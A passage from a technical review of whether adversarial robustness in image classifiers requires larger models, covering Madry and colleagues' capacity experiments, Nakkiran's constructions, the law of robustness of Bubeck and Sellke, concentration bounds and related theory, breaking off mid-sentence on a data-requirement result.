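Mądry and colleagues give a geometric reason why robustness should need a more complex classifier. Their reason does not depend on how linear networks are. An accurate classifier has to put each training point on the correct side of its boundary. A robust one has to do the same for every input the attacker can reach from that point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, those inputs form a box around the point, and a straight line that separates the points may still cut through the boxes.

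Suppose ten points stand one unit apart in a row, alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below a horizontal line. The points above belong to one class and those below to the other, so the line separates them perfectly. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.3 in each coordinate, the point can land anywhere in a square box around its original position. Every box straddles the line, and no other straight line separates the two classes of boxes. The boxes do not overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it has to wind between them and cross the horizontal line nine times.

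The picture makes it plausible that robust classification needs more capacity. How much more depends on how natural images are positioned relative to one another. If the points in the example were 0.5 above and below the line instead of 0.1, the line would also separate the boxes, and robustness would need no extra complexity.

### Capacity experiments on digits and photographs

To test the idea, Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size in three ways: on unperturbed images, on images altered by the one-step attack, and on images altered by PGD. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units. They made larger networks by repeatedly doubling all three numbers. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel.

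In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the results of training against PGD on MNIST off the published graph. Robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% near 3 million. The 10% is the score of small networks that collapsed and gave every digit the same label, so the jump is between networks that learned nothing and networks that learned the task under attack. This makes it weaker evidence for a capacity threshold than it looks, and it does not show that robustness rises gradually among networks that all work.

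The robust network's parameters also raise doubts about what its extra capacity was for. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active after training, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, so it ignores any pixel darker than a threshold, and small changes to a black pixel have no effect. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues that a network that leaves most of its filters unused is poor evidence that capacity improves robustness, and that surplus capacity is a liability.

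The objection has some merit. The network one doubling below the jump had four filters in its first layer, one more than the robust network used, so a shortage of filters there probably did not cause its failure. It may have lacked capacity in later layers, or training may have needed spare filters to find the useful ones. Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

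The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives each network's accuracy on unperturbed images and under three attacks, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network and training | Unperturbed | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
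| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Narrow, against one-step attack | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, against one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, against PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

With standard training, the wide network is somewhat more accurate under the one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues conclude that capacity alone helps. Under twenty steps of PGD, its accuracy is less than three percentage points higher, and it still misclassifies more than 96% of images.

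At both sizes, networks trained against the one-step attack did better on images perturbed by that attack than on unperturbed ones, yet PGD defeated them completely. The one-step attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them. The larger network learned this more thoroughly but was no more robust.

With training against PGD, the wide network is more accurate in every column, but most of the improvement is in ordinary accuracy, which rises by 7.9 points. Accuracy under the strongest attack rises by only 2.1. The ratio of accuracy under that attack to ordinary accuracy is about 55% for the narrow network and about 52% for the wide one, so the attack succeeds on a slightly larger share of the images that the wide network had classified correctly.

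The training method made a far larger difference than width. The wide network keeps 3.5% accuracy under attack after standard training and 45.8% after training against PGD, with the same number of parameters. Too little capacity therefore cannot be the main reason the network is so fragile after standard training, though it may still limit how robust adversarial training can make the network.

Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks better resist transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that progressively wider networks better resisted gradient-based attacks but did not resist an optimization-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, and concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. That conclusion may not extend to networks trained against PGD,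 because the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46.8% accuracy under a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, about the same as under PGD.

### A task where every linear classifier is fragile

Experiments of this kind cannot prove that no small robust network exists, since training may have failed to find one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) instead constructs tasks where he can prove that no simple classifier is robust. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and asks why training does not find them. Robust classifiers might need more training examples, take more computation to learn, or have to be more complex. His constructions show that the need for complexity can be an obstacle on its own.

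In the simpler construction, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has n coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, so a single coordinate barely helps predict the label. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

With 40,000 coordinates, the classifier that adds them up and reports the sign of the total is very accurate. When y = 1, the sum averages 0.02 × 40,000 = 800, with a standard deviation of about 200. The classifier errs only if the sum falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 30,000 inputs. Adding random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 to every coordinate raises the standard deviation to about 208, and the classifier still errs only about once in 16,000 inputs. But an attacker who lowers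 every coordinate by 0.5 reduces the sum by 20,000, 25 times its average. Even lowering each coordinate by 0.03 would make the classifier wrong on about 98% of inputs.

Other weights do not help. For a linear classifier with weights w, the average evidence for the correct label is at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the attacker can remove 0.5 times that sum. The classifier could rely on a single coordinate, which a change of 0.5 cannot flip, but then it is wrong 49% of the time even without an attack. Using more coordinates makes it more accurate and also easier to attack. Nakkiran proves a version of this trade-off for classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. For some constant γ, every such classifier satisfies

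(error under attack) + (error without attack)^γ ≥ 1.

As the ordinary error approaches zero, the error under attack approaches 100%.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding them up. A change of 0.5 cannot push a coordinate past zero, so rounding restores the original input. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, not from the task. The thresholds in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues work similarly and also depend on nearly binary inputs.

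Nakkiran concedes that rounding is an unsatisfying kind of complexity, because it only adds a simple step in front of a simple classifier. In his other construction, a robust classifier needs exponentially more time than an accurate one. The input contains a string z of n random bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no reasonably fast program can predict much better than by guessing. The input also contains one extra number, equal to ε when the label is 1 and to zero when it is 0. A classifier that reads this number is always right. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can erase the difference, and then the classifier has to compute g(z), which takes time exponential in n. For small ε, a robust classifier exists, since rounding recovers z, but no fast one does. In a fuller version, which spreads the extra number's information over many coordinates, a simple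 classifier also withstands random noise.

The extra number is what Nakkiran calls an "easy but fragile" feature, like brightness in the line-drawing task of Fawzi and colleagues. He says such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests instead one that is hard only for neural networks of a given size, which is closer to the claim that today's networks are too small. Natural images would support that claim only if their labels were much harder to compute without the fragile features, and a constructed example gives no evidence on whether they are.

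### Network sizes for training data and for new data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, ask how many parameters a network needs to generalize robustly. They start from the observation that adversarial training can bring robust accuracy close to 100% on the training images but leave it much lower on new ones. They assume that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists for perturbations smaller than ε. One such classifier assigns each input to the nearer of the two classes.

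A network with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify all N training examples in d dimensions robustly against perturbations smaller than ε/2. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, Nd is about 47 million. The paper's lower bound grows with √(Nd), which is about 7,000 for MNIST before an unspecified constant. The two bounds are far apart, but even at the higher one, a network of practical size can be robust on its training data.

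New data can require far more. Li and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which a plane separates the two classes perfectly, and yet any network of rectified linear units with fewer than roughly

(2ε)^(−(d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. With ε = 0.05 and d = 784, this is about 10^130 parameters. Without an attacker, a linear classifier is enough, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a number of examples proportional to d.

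The proof extends the row of points above and below a line to many dimensions. Li and colleagues place a grid of points on a plane, with K = 1/(2ε) positions along each of d − 1 directions. They then give each point an arbitrary label and move it slightly above or below the plane to match. The plane separates the two classes whatever the labels are. But an attacker can push any point back onto the plane, so a robust classifier can't use a point's height and has to encode the label for each of the K^(d−1) positions.

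There are 2 to the power K^(d−1) possible tables. The number of labellings that a class of networks can produce depends on its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For networks with n parameters, the VC dimension grows only polynomially with n. Networks of a given size can therefore fit every table, even with 10% of positions wrong, only if that size is exponential in d. For any smaller size, there is at least one table that no network of that size can fit. The argument applies to any model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with its number of parameters, which includes most ordinary neural networks.

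Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new data because models have limited expressive power, rather than because training methods are weak. The theorem does not settle this for natural images, because it concerns the worst table. A typical table of that kind is random, with no pattern linking one position to the next, so a learner that had seen some of the positions could not predict the rest under attack, however large its network. The example therefore involves too little data as well as too little capacity, and photographs of cats and ships presumably have far more regular labels.

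Another theorem in the same paper shows that if the only assumption is that the classes are well separated, even ordinary accuracy without any attacker requires exponentially many parameters in the worst case. This worst case can be misleading, because practical networks do classify photographs accurately. Natural images must therefore have structure that the assumption leaves out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they went on to study linearly separable classes.

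They also consider inputs that lie on a surface of only k dimensions within the d-dimensional space, as many researchers believe natural images do. The required size is then roughly exponential in k instead of d. They cite work that reduced MNIST digits to about 10 dimensions. The lower bound in this case is

(2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2),

multiplied by an unspecified constant. With k = 10, d = 784 and ε = 0.05, the expression is about 2, so it places no practical limit on the size of the network. The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, whereas ordinary attacks can change pixels in ways that take an image off it. For digits, then, the theory neither requires a very large network nor guarantees that a moderate one can withstand the attacks researchers actually use.

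## The law of robustness: how many parameters a smooth fit needs

Li and colleagues' lower bound concerns the worst possible task. Other theoretical work examines how large a model must be to fit typical random data robustly, and measures robustness by smoothness. Suppose a classifier scores each training example 1 or −1. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so an attacker must move an example by at least 1/L to bring its score to zero. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness at every example the classifier fits.

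Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured how small L can be for a network with one hidden layer, which they count as two layers. Given n random inputs with random labels, they proposed that with high probability any such network with k hidden neurons that fits the data has

L ≥ c√(n/k),

where c is a constant. Keeping L at a fixed level would then take about one neuron per example. Merely fitting the data takes about one neuron for every d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions.

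The conjecture was hard to prove because it allows weights of any size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved several special cases. According to *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021), they also proved a weaker version that replaces L with a simple upper bound computed from the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) settled the case of bounded weights.

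### The theorem for general models

Each hidden neuron has about d weights, so a network with k neurons has about p = kd parameters, and √(n/k) equals √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound of this second form for almost any model with adjustable parameters, including deep networks. Let the labels yᵢ lie between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, every function f in the model class whose training error satisfies

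(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε

has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The condition on the training error means that the model fits the data below the noise level. Even a model that made the best possible prediction for every input would have a training error of about σ², because no model can predict the noise. A model with a lower error must have memorised some of the noise. Networks trained until they match every label do this whenever some labels are wrong at random.

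The theorem also requires the parameters to be at most polynomially large in n and d, and the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry. A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ).

On such data, a smooth function of many variables is almost constant. With d = 1,000, L = 1 and c = 1, fewer than one input in 200 million gives a value that differs from the function's average by 0.2 or more. The condition holds for points spread evenly over a sphere or a hypercube and for suitably scaled Gaussian data. It also holds on some curved surfaces of lower dimension, where the dimension of the surface replaces d. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which suits images that form separate clusters.

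### Why small smooth models cannot fit random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1 and the model must fit them exactly.

If a single function f, chosen before the data are drawn, has an average value of zero or less, then a score of 1 is at least 1 above its average. By isoperimetry, f gives such a score with probability about exp(−d/L²), dropping constants. If its average is above zero, a score of −1 is equally rare. So f rarely matches one of the two labels. About half the examples carry that label, and the examples are independent, so f fits all of them with probability about exp(−nd/L²).

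The probability that at least one function in a class of N fits the data is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, N exp(−nd/L²), by the union bound. This sum is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N).

A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so its model class is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke lay a fine grid over the parameter values, so that every network in the class computes nearly the same function as some network on the grid. If each of the p parameters has G possible values, the grid contains N = G^p networks, and log N = p log G. Substituting p log G for log N gives L ≥ √(nd/(p log G)), which is the law with its logarithmic factor.

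For general labels, the proof splits each label into a predictable part and a noise term zᵢ. If a function f has training error ε below the noise level, it must correlate with the noise, with the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ at least ε/4. This is extremely unlikely for any fixed smooth function, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

The grid also explains why the law limits the size of the parameters. A single number of unlimited size can store an unlimited amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke use this to construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of n random labels, for any n up to 2^d/100. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^(3/2), whereas the law would require about √(nd), which is larger once n is well above d². The network's activation function is so complicated that they cannot write it down explicitly, so the example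 doesn't show how ordinary networks behave.

The original conjecture about two-layer networks had no such limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, claims a proof for rectified linear units and other piecewise linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Each hidden unit of this kind adds a kink to the network's score along a plane. The slope there cannot jump by more than 2L, because it lies between −L and L on both sides. Smoothness itself therefore limits the strength of each kink, so Shmalo can count functions instead of weights. Smooth activations have no kinks, and the conjecture remains open for them except at very small widths.

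### A worked example and a matching construction

A dataset of 60,000 examples with an effective dimension of 15 has nd = 900,000. With coin-flip labels and a perfect fit, ε/σ equals 1. If we ignore the other constants and the logarithms, a model with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant L of at least √15, or about 3.9, so the guaranteed distance 1/L is at most 0.26. The lower bound on L falls to 2 with 225,000 parameters and to 1 with 900,000, because halving it takes four times as many parameters.

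Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 almost certainly lie at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. One can therefore place a smooth bump on each training point, of height yᵢ and falling to zero at distance 1, and add the bumps up:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖), with g(0) = 1 and g(a) = 0 for a ≥ 1.

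This function fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded however large n and d are. Its parameters are the training points and their labels, n(d + 1) numbers in all.

A fit can use fewer parameters by first projecting the points onto m = p/n dimensions. The projection shrinks the distances between points to about √(m/d) of their original size, so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(d/m) = √(nd/p). This matches the law for any p between about n (up to a logarithmic factor) and nd.

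The construction also shows that a model can attain the bound by storing the whole training set and still be unable to classify new points. A new random point on the sphere almost certainly lies at a distance of more than 1 from every training point, so the function gives it a score of zero.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

In a comparison they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke test the law against the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and two studies they cite estimate an effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allow for 15 to 150, partly because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Multiplying this range by the 60,000 images gives about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The older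 rule of one parameter per example gives on the order of 10⁴, which is further from the observed range.

The agreement is loose. Some of the networks reached about 90% robust accuracy with fewer parameters than the low end of the prediction, which would be impossible if the estimate were a strict minimum. The experiment measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns fit to the training images and slope in ℓ2 distance.

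The comparison also leaves out the factor ε/σ. Suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, close to how Bubeck and Sellke suggest thinking about the noise in MNIST. Then σ² is about 0.08. For a perfect fit, ε equals σ², so the law requires about σ²nd/L² parameters. With nd = 900,000 and L = 1, that is about 70,000 instead of 900,000. The logarithmic factor and a factor of 10⁴ in the simplest version of the theorem lower the requirement further, though a sharper proof might remove much of the factor of 10⁴. The law is therefore more informative about how the required size grows with n and d than about the size itself.

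For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke start from 14 million images with about 200,000 pixel values each. They guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, and estimate that a smooth fit needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 10⁸ and 10⁹. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet simply because networks were about a hundred times too small.

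This is the most striking form of the claim that today's models are too inflexible, but it depends almost entirely on the guess for ImageNet's effective dimension. One of the studies they cite for MNIST puts that dimension at about 40. Multiplying 40 by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, and researchers had already built models of that size. The number of images to use is also uncertain, because the full ImageNet collection has 14 million but the standard benchmark uses only about 1.3 million for training.

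A fragile network with 10¹¹ parameters would not refute the conjecture, which holds that size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A robust network with 10⁹ parameters would count against the estimate, although the explanation could be that the effective dimension is lower than Bubeck and Sellke supposed.

### What the law does not imply

Under the law of robustness, a model must be large to fit noisy data smoothly, but the law does not guarantee that a large model will be smooth. It is therefore a version of the impossibility claim, and it supports the scaling claim only if current models lack robustness because they are too small.

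The law also concerns a function's steepest slope anywhere, which is its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is steep in a few tiny regions and nearly flat elsewhere, so a large Lipschitz constant does not imply low average robustness on new inputs. It does not imply fragility at the training points either. For example, Nakkiran's rounding classifier jumps abruptly at its threshold but is robust. A theorem by Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) is more relevant to classifiers like this. As Bubeck and Sellke describe it, any model class that can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n points has a VC dimension of order at least nd. This is also a worst-case result, because the model class must handle every such set.

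The law depends on label noise. Without it, the true rule might be a simple smooth function that a small model can represent, and the lower bound could not hold. Some noise is realistic. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. But Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, before the model memorises the noise. They cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping improved robustness. If fitting the noise makes networks steep, stopping training earlier is an alternative to making the networks larger.

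The law still applies when a large network is shrunk after training. If only s of a network's p parameters are non-zero, the bound depends on s and only logarithmically on p. A small network distilled from a large one (trained to imitate it) therefore needs nearly as many parameters as if it had been trained directly.

The effect of depth is less clear. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which falls as D grows. Taken at face value, this favours adding parameters through depth rather than width. Husain and Balle likewise derive a bound that falls exponentially with the number of layers. However, the bound may be smaller for deep networks only because the proof is weaker for them. Bubeck and Sellke find that the effect of depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms, an upper estimate of L, grows at most polynomially. They know of no example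 in which depth gives the full benefit the first formula allows.

The choice of smoothness measure matters too. Bubeck and Sellke report earlier work in which a two-layer network can be both as small as possible and as smooth as possible when smoothness is measured by the Barron norm.

### The weaker law without isoperimetry

No one has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption and require only that the inputs lie within a bounded region. For models with p parameters of moderate size, they prove that fitting below the noise level forces a Lipschitz constant of order at least

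ε√(n/p).

The bound loses the factor √d because a smooth function on arbitrary data need not be almost constant. Its values still have limited spread because the region is bounded, but that spread no longer shrinks as d grows. In the worked example, ignoring constants, 60,000 parameters would be enough to lower the bound to 1, compared with 900,000 under isoperimetry.

Wu and colleagues suggest that about one parameter per example may therefore suffice for a robust fit. They find this consistent with reports that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can robustly fit ImageNet. But lowering the minimum number of parameters does not show that a robust model of that size exists. For data that satisfy isoperimetry, Bubeck and Sellke's stronger requirement still applies.

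Wu and colleagues also say they confirm the two-layer conjecture without isoperimetry. This appears to be a mistake, because they state the conjecture in terms of the number of parameters p, while the original uses the number of neurons k. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d. Their argument that the bound is tight relies on the same substitution.

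Wu and colleagues also show that, whatever the model's size, every function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order at least εn^(1/d). As more points crowd into a bounded region, examples with conflicting noisy labels get closer together, and any function that fits them must be steep. They conclude that very large datasets hurt robustness, but the effect is negligible unless n is exponential in d. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 2.1 when d is 15 and 1.01 when d is 784, and the theorem's explicit constants reduce the bound by a factor of more than 700. The result also concerns memorised noise, so it gives no reason to expect that more data makes a model less robust on new inputs.

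### From training fit to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between the law and robust generalization as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach it through the robust loss, which is the largest squared error an attacker can cause by moving the input a distance of at most s. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the attacker can raise the error at a training point by only a limited amount. The robust training loss is therefore at most (√T + Ls)², where T is the ordinary training loss. On new data the loss cannot fall below σ², with or without an attacker. The gap between the two is at least

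σ² − (√T + Ls)².

With coin-flip labels, σ² is 1. If T = 0.25, L = 1 and s = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.36, while the robust loss on new data is at least 1. A smooth model that has memorised noise can therefore look robust on its training set and do badly on new data. Most of this gap would exist without any attack, so it comes mainly from the memorised noise, not from adversarial vulnerability.

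More and colleagues then measure the richness of a function class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely functions in the class can follow random signs. A large gap requires high complexity, which for smooth functions requires a large L. Applying this argument to all smooth functions gives the same order that Wu and colleagues found, n^(1/d). Restricting it to functions with a small robust loss gives a bound that depends on the attack size s.

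The local bound does not strengthen the law, because for a fixed s it levels off as n grows, while the bound of Wu and colleagues covers the same functions and keeps rising. More and colleagues also state that their bounds do not depend directly on the number of parameters. Their work connects smoothness to robust generalization but does not establish whether a larger model generalizes more robustly.

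### Capacity and in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue for a benefit of size in a different setting, in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Their theory covers a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention, on synthetic tasks. In each task, the model sees N examples of a linear relation between d inputs and an output, and predicts the output for a new input. The adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ, rather than perturbing the new input. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

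They bound the worst-case error by the ordinary error plus

C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

and a small term of order 1/N. Here m is the dimension of each attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the prompt. Unlike the law of robustness, this is an upper bound on error, so it would show that capacity is sufficient for robustness. From it Zhang and colleagues infer that the largest shift a model can safely withstand grows as √m.

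The derivation has two weaknesses. First, the factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how attention heads scale, but the derivation's own formula for the model's sensitivity to the task does not contain m. Second, even if the bound is correct, its other main term does not shrink as m grows. For a fixed number of examples and a fixed tolerance for extra error, the guaranteed shift therefore levels off rather than continuing to grow as √m.

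In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the safe shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted m^0.5. Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters in what they call a qualitative stress test. They flipped some of the example labels in the prompt and recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 3-billion model tolerated a slightly larger share than the 7-billion one, 0.60 against 0.57. In another family, a model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated less than one with 590 million.

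Shares above one half are hard to interpret as robust in-context learning. They exceed the maximum of 0.5 given in the description of the experiment. Also, a model that learns the task from mostly wrong labels should give wrong answers, so one that still answers correctly is probably relying on prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues recognise this effect, which they call "pseudo-robustness", in their sentiment task, but regard their main task, telling safe from unsafe text, as a real test of learning from the prompt. Across all 21 models, the tolerated share correlated strongly with accuracy on unaltered prompts (r = 0.90), so much of the apparent benefit of size may come from larger models being better at the task.

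## The opposing views: too little data, fragile features or a failure of learning

A network is too inflexible only if no setting of its parameters makes it both robust and accurate. Researchers who doubt the flexibility argument blame the geometry of the data, the number of training examples, the patterns a network learns when trained for accuracy, or the training algorithm. If geometry were the obstacle, no model of any size would be robust. A larger network would help little if the obstacle were the data or the training, until one of those changed.

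A network may lack robustness because it can't represent a more robust function or because training fails to find one. One way to tell which is to keep the architecture fixed and change something else. If the network becomes more robust, its architecture could represent a more robust function all along. For example, adversarial training made the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues far more robust without changing its size.

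### Whether any robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues give a simple condition for existence in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Suppose that inputs from two classes are always at least 2r apart, and let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all possible inputs in each class. A suitable score is

f(x) = ( dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊) ) / 2r.

Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most one unit, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input in the positive class has a score of at least 1, so an attacker must move it by at least r to bring the score to zero. The sign of f assigns each input to the nearer class, and this classifier therefore has 100% robust accuracy against any perturbation smaller than r.

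Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image collections are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist at the usual perturbation limits. This is good evidence against the view that robustness is impossible in principle, although in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people judged that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. It is not evidence about flexibility, because computing f requires the complete sets of possible inputs and the theorem doesn't limit the size of the network needed. Li and colleagues assume the same kind of separation and construct tasks that require a network of exponential size.

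Other theorems apply to every classifier and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, begin with inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. With probability at least

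1 − V √(π/8) exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 ),

the classifier either mislabels a random member of the class or changes its answer within a distance ε of it.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which is closely related to the condition in the law of robustness. The region with other labels covers at least half of the sphere. If we extend that region by ε in every direction, it covers at least as much of the sphere as a half sphere extended by ε would. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so almost nothing remains outside the extended region. For a class spread evenly over half of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, V is 2, and at least 99% of the class is either mislabelled or within 0.1 of a change of label. This holds for a boundary of any shape, so a more flexible classifier has the same limit.

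Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead. For ℓ2 perturbations the corresponding probability is at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class within the cube. With U = 2 and ε = 1, this exceeds 99.9%, although the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 images is about 55 units long.

The bound is weak because U can be very large. If a class fills only half the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, its density is 2^3072, and the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. Real photographs presumably occupy a far smaller part of the cube. The formula is the same for ℓ∞ attacks, and at the usual limit of 8/255 it gives no information even for a class spread evenly over the whole cube.

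*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, the 2018 paper by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, assumes that a generator turns random Gaussian vectors into images, so it doesn't need to work with pixel density. Suppose that moving the vector by one unit moves the image by at most L, and that the classifier gives each of two labels to half of the images. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian vectors then implies that about 95% of images lie within 2L of an image with the other label. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 units apart, so a step of 2 is short. The result applies to real images only to the extent that the generator reproduces them faithfully, and it is weak when L is large.

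### Measuring the geometric limit on real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how tight such limits are on actual datasets. A classifier with risk α misclassifies a share α of inputs, and an attacker can succeed on every input within ε of the region of misclassified inputs. The geometric limit is therefore the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a region containing a share α of them, whatever the region's shape.

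The researchers looked for favourable regions under ℓ∞ attacks by covering the densest clusters of images with boxes and treating everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40 boxes, the error region contained 14.2% of the test images, and 29.2% were either in it or close enough for an attack to move them into it. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar ordinary error of 12.7%, but its error under attack was 53.0%. The geometry of the data therefore leaves about 24 percentage points of the network's error under attack unexplained. With a smaller error region containing 5.9% of the images, 18.1% were within reach.

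On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the estimate was 8.3% and the measured error under attack was 10.7%, so that network may be close to the best possible for its ordinary error. The limits on achievable robustness are much less restrictive under ℓ2 attacks. One region on CIFAR-10 grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% when extended by 0.49, close to the usual perturbation limit of 0.5.

These figures probably overstate the geometric obstacle, because a better search could find an even more favourable region. They also do not show how to build the classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume correct labels everywhere outside the error region, and a network that supplied those labels might have to be very large or might be impossible to train. Their measurements are therefore consistent with both the flexibility argument and the arguments about data and learning.

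Shafahi and colleagues also give evidence that high dimension alone is not the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. In ℓ2 distance, doubling the width and height of an image exactly doubles the perturbation at which the fundamental limit applies, so the task is no harder relative to the size of the image. Yet networks with standard training were far more fragile on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the networks roughly doubled with each doubling of width, as the theory predicts, so the extra fragility of the first networks came from how they were trained.

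Their comparison with photographs gives more support to an explanation based on task difficulty. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values (3,072) as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136), but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool with either kind of training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater complexity of photographs, which spread over more of the cube. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard similarly claim that harder tasks produce more fragile classifiers, but the limit proposed by Shafahi and colleagues would apply to flexible and inflexible models alike.

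### Too little data

Even if a robust classifier exists and the network can represent it, the training examples may not contain enough information to identify it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that this can happen in a very simple task. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise,

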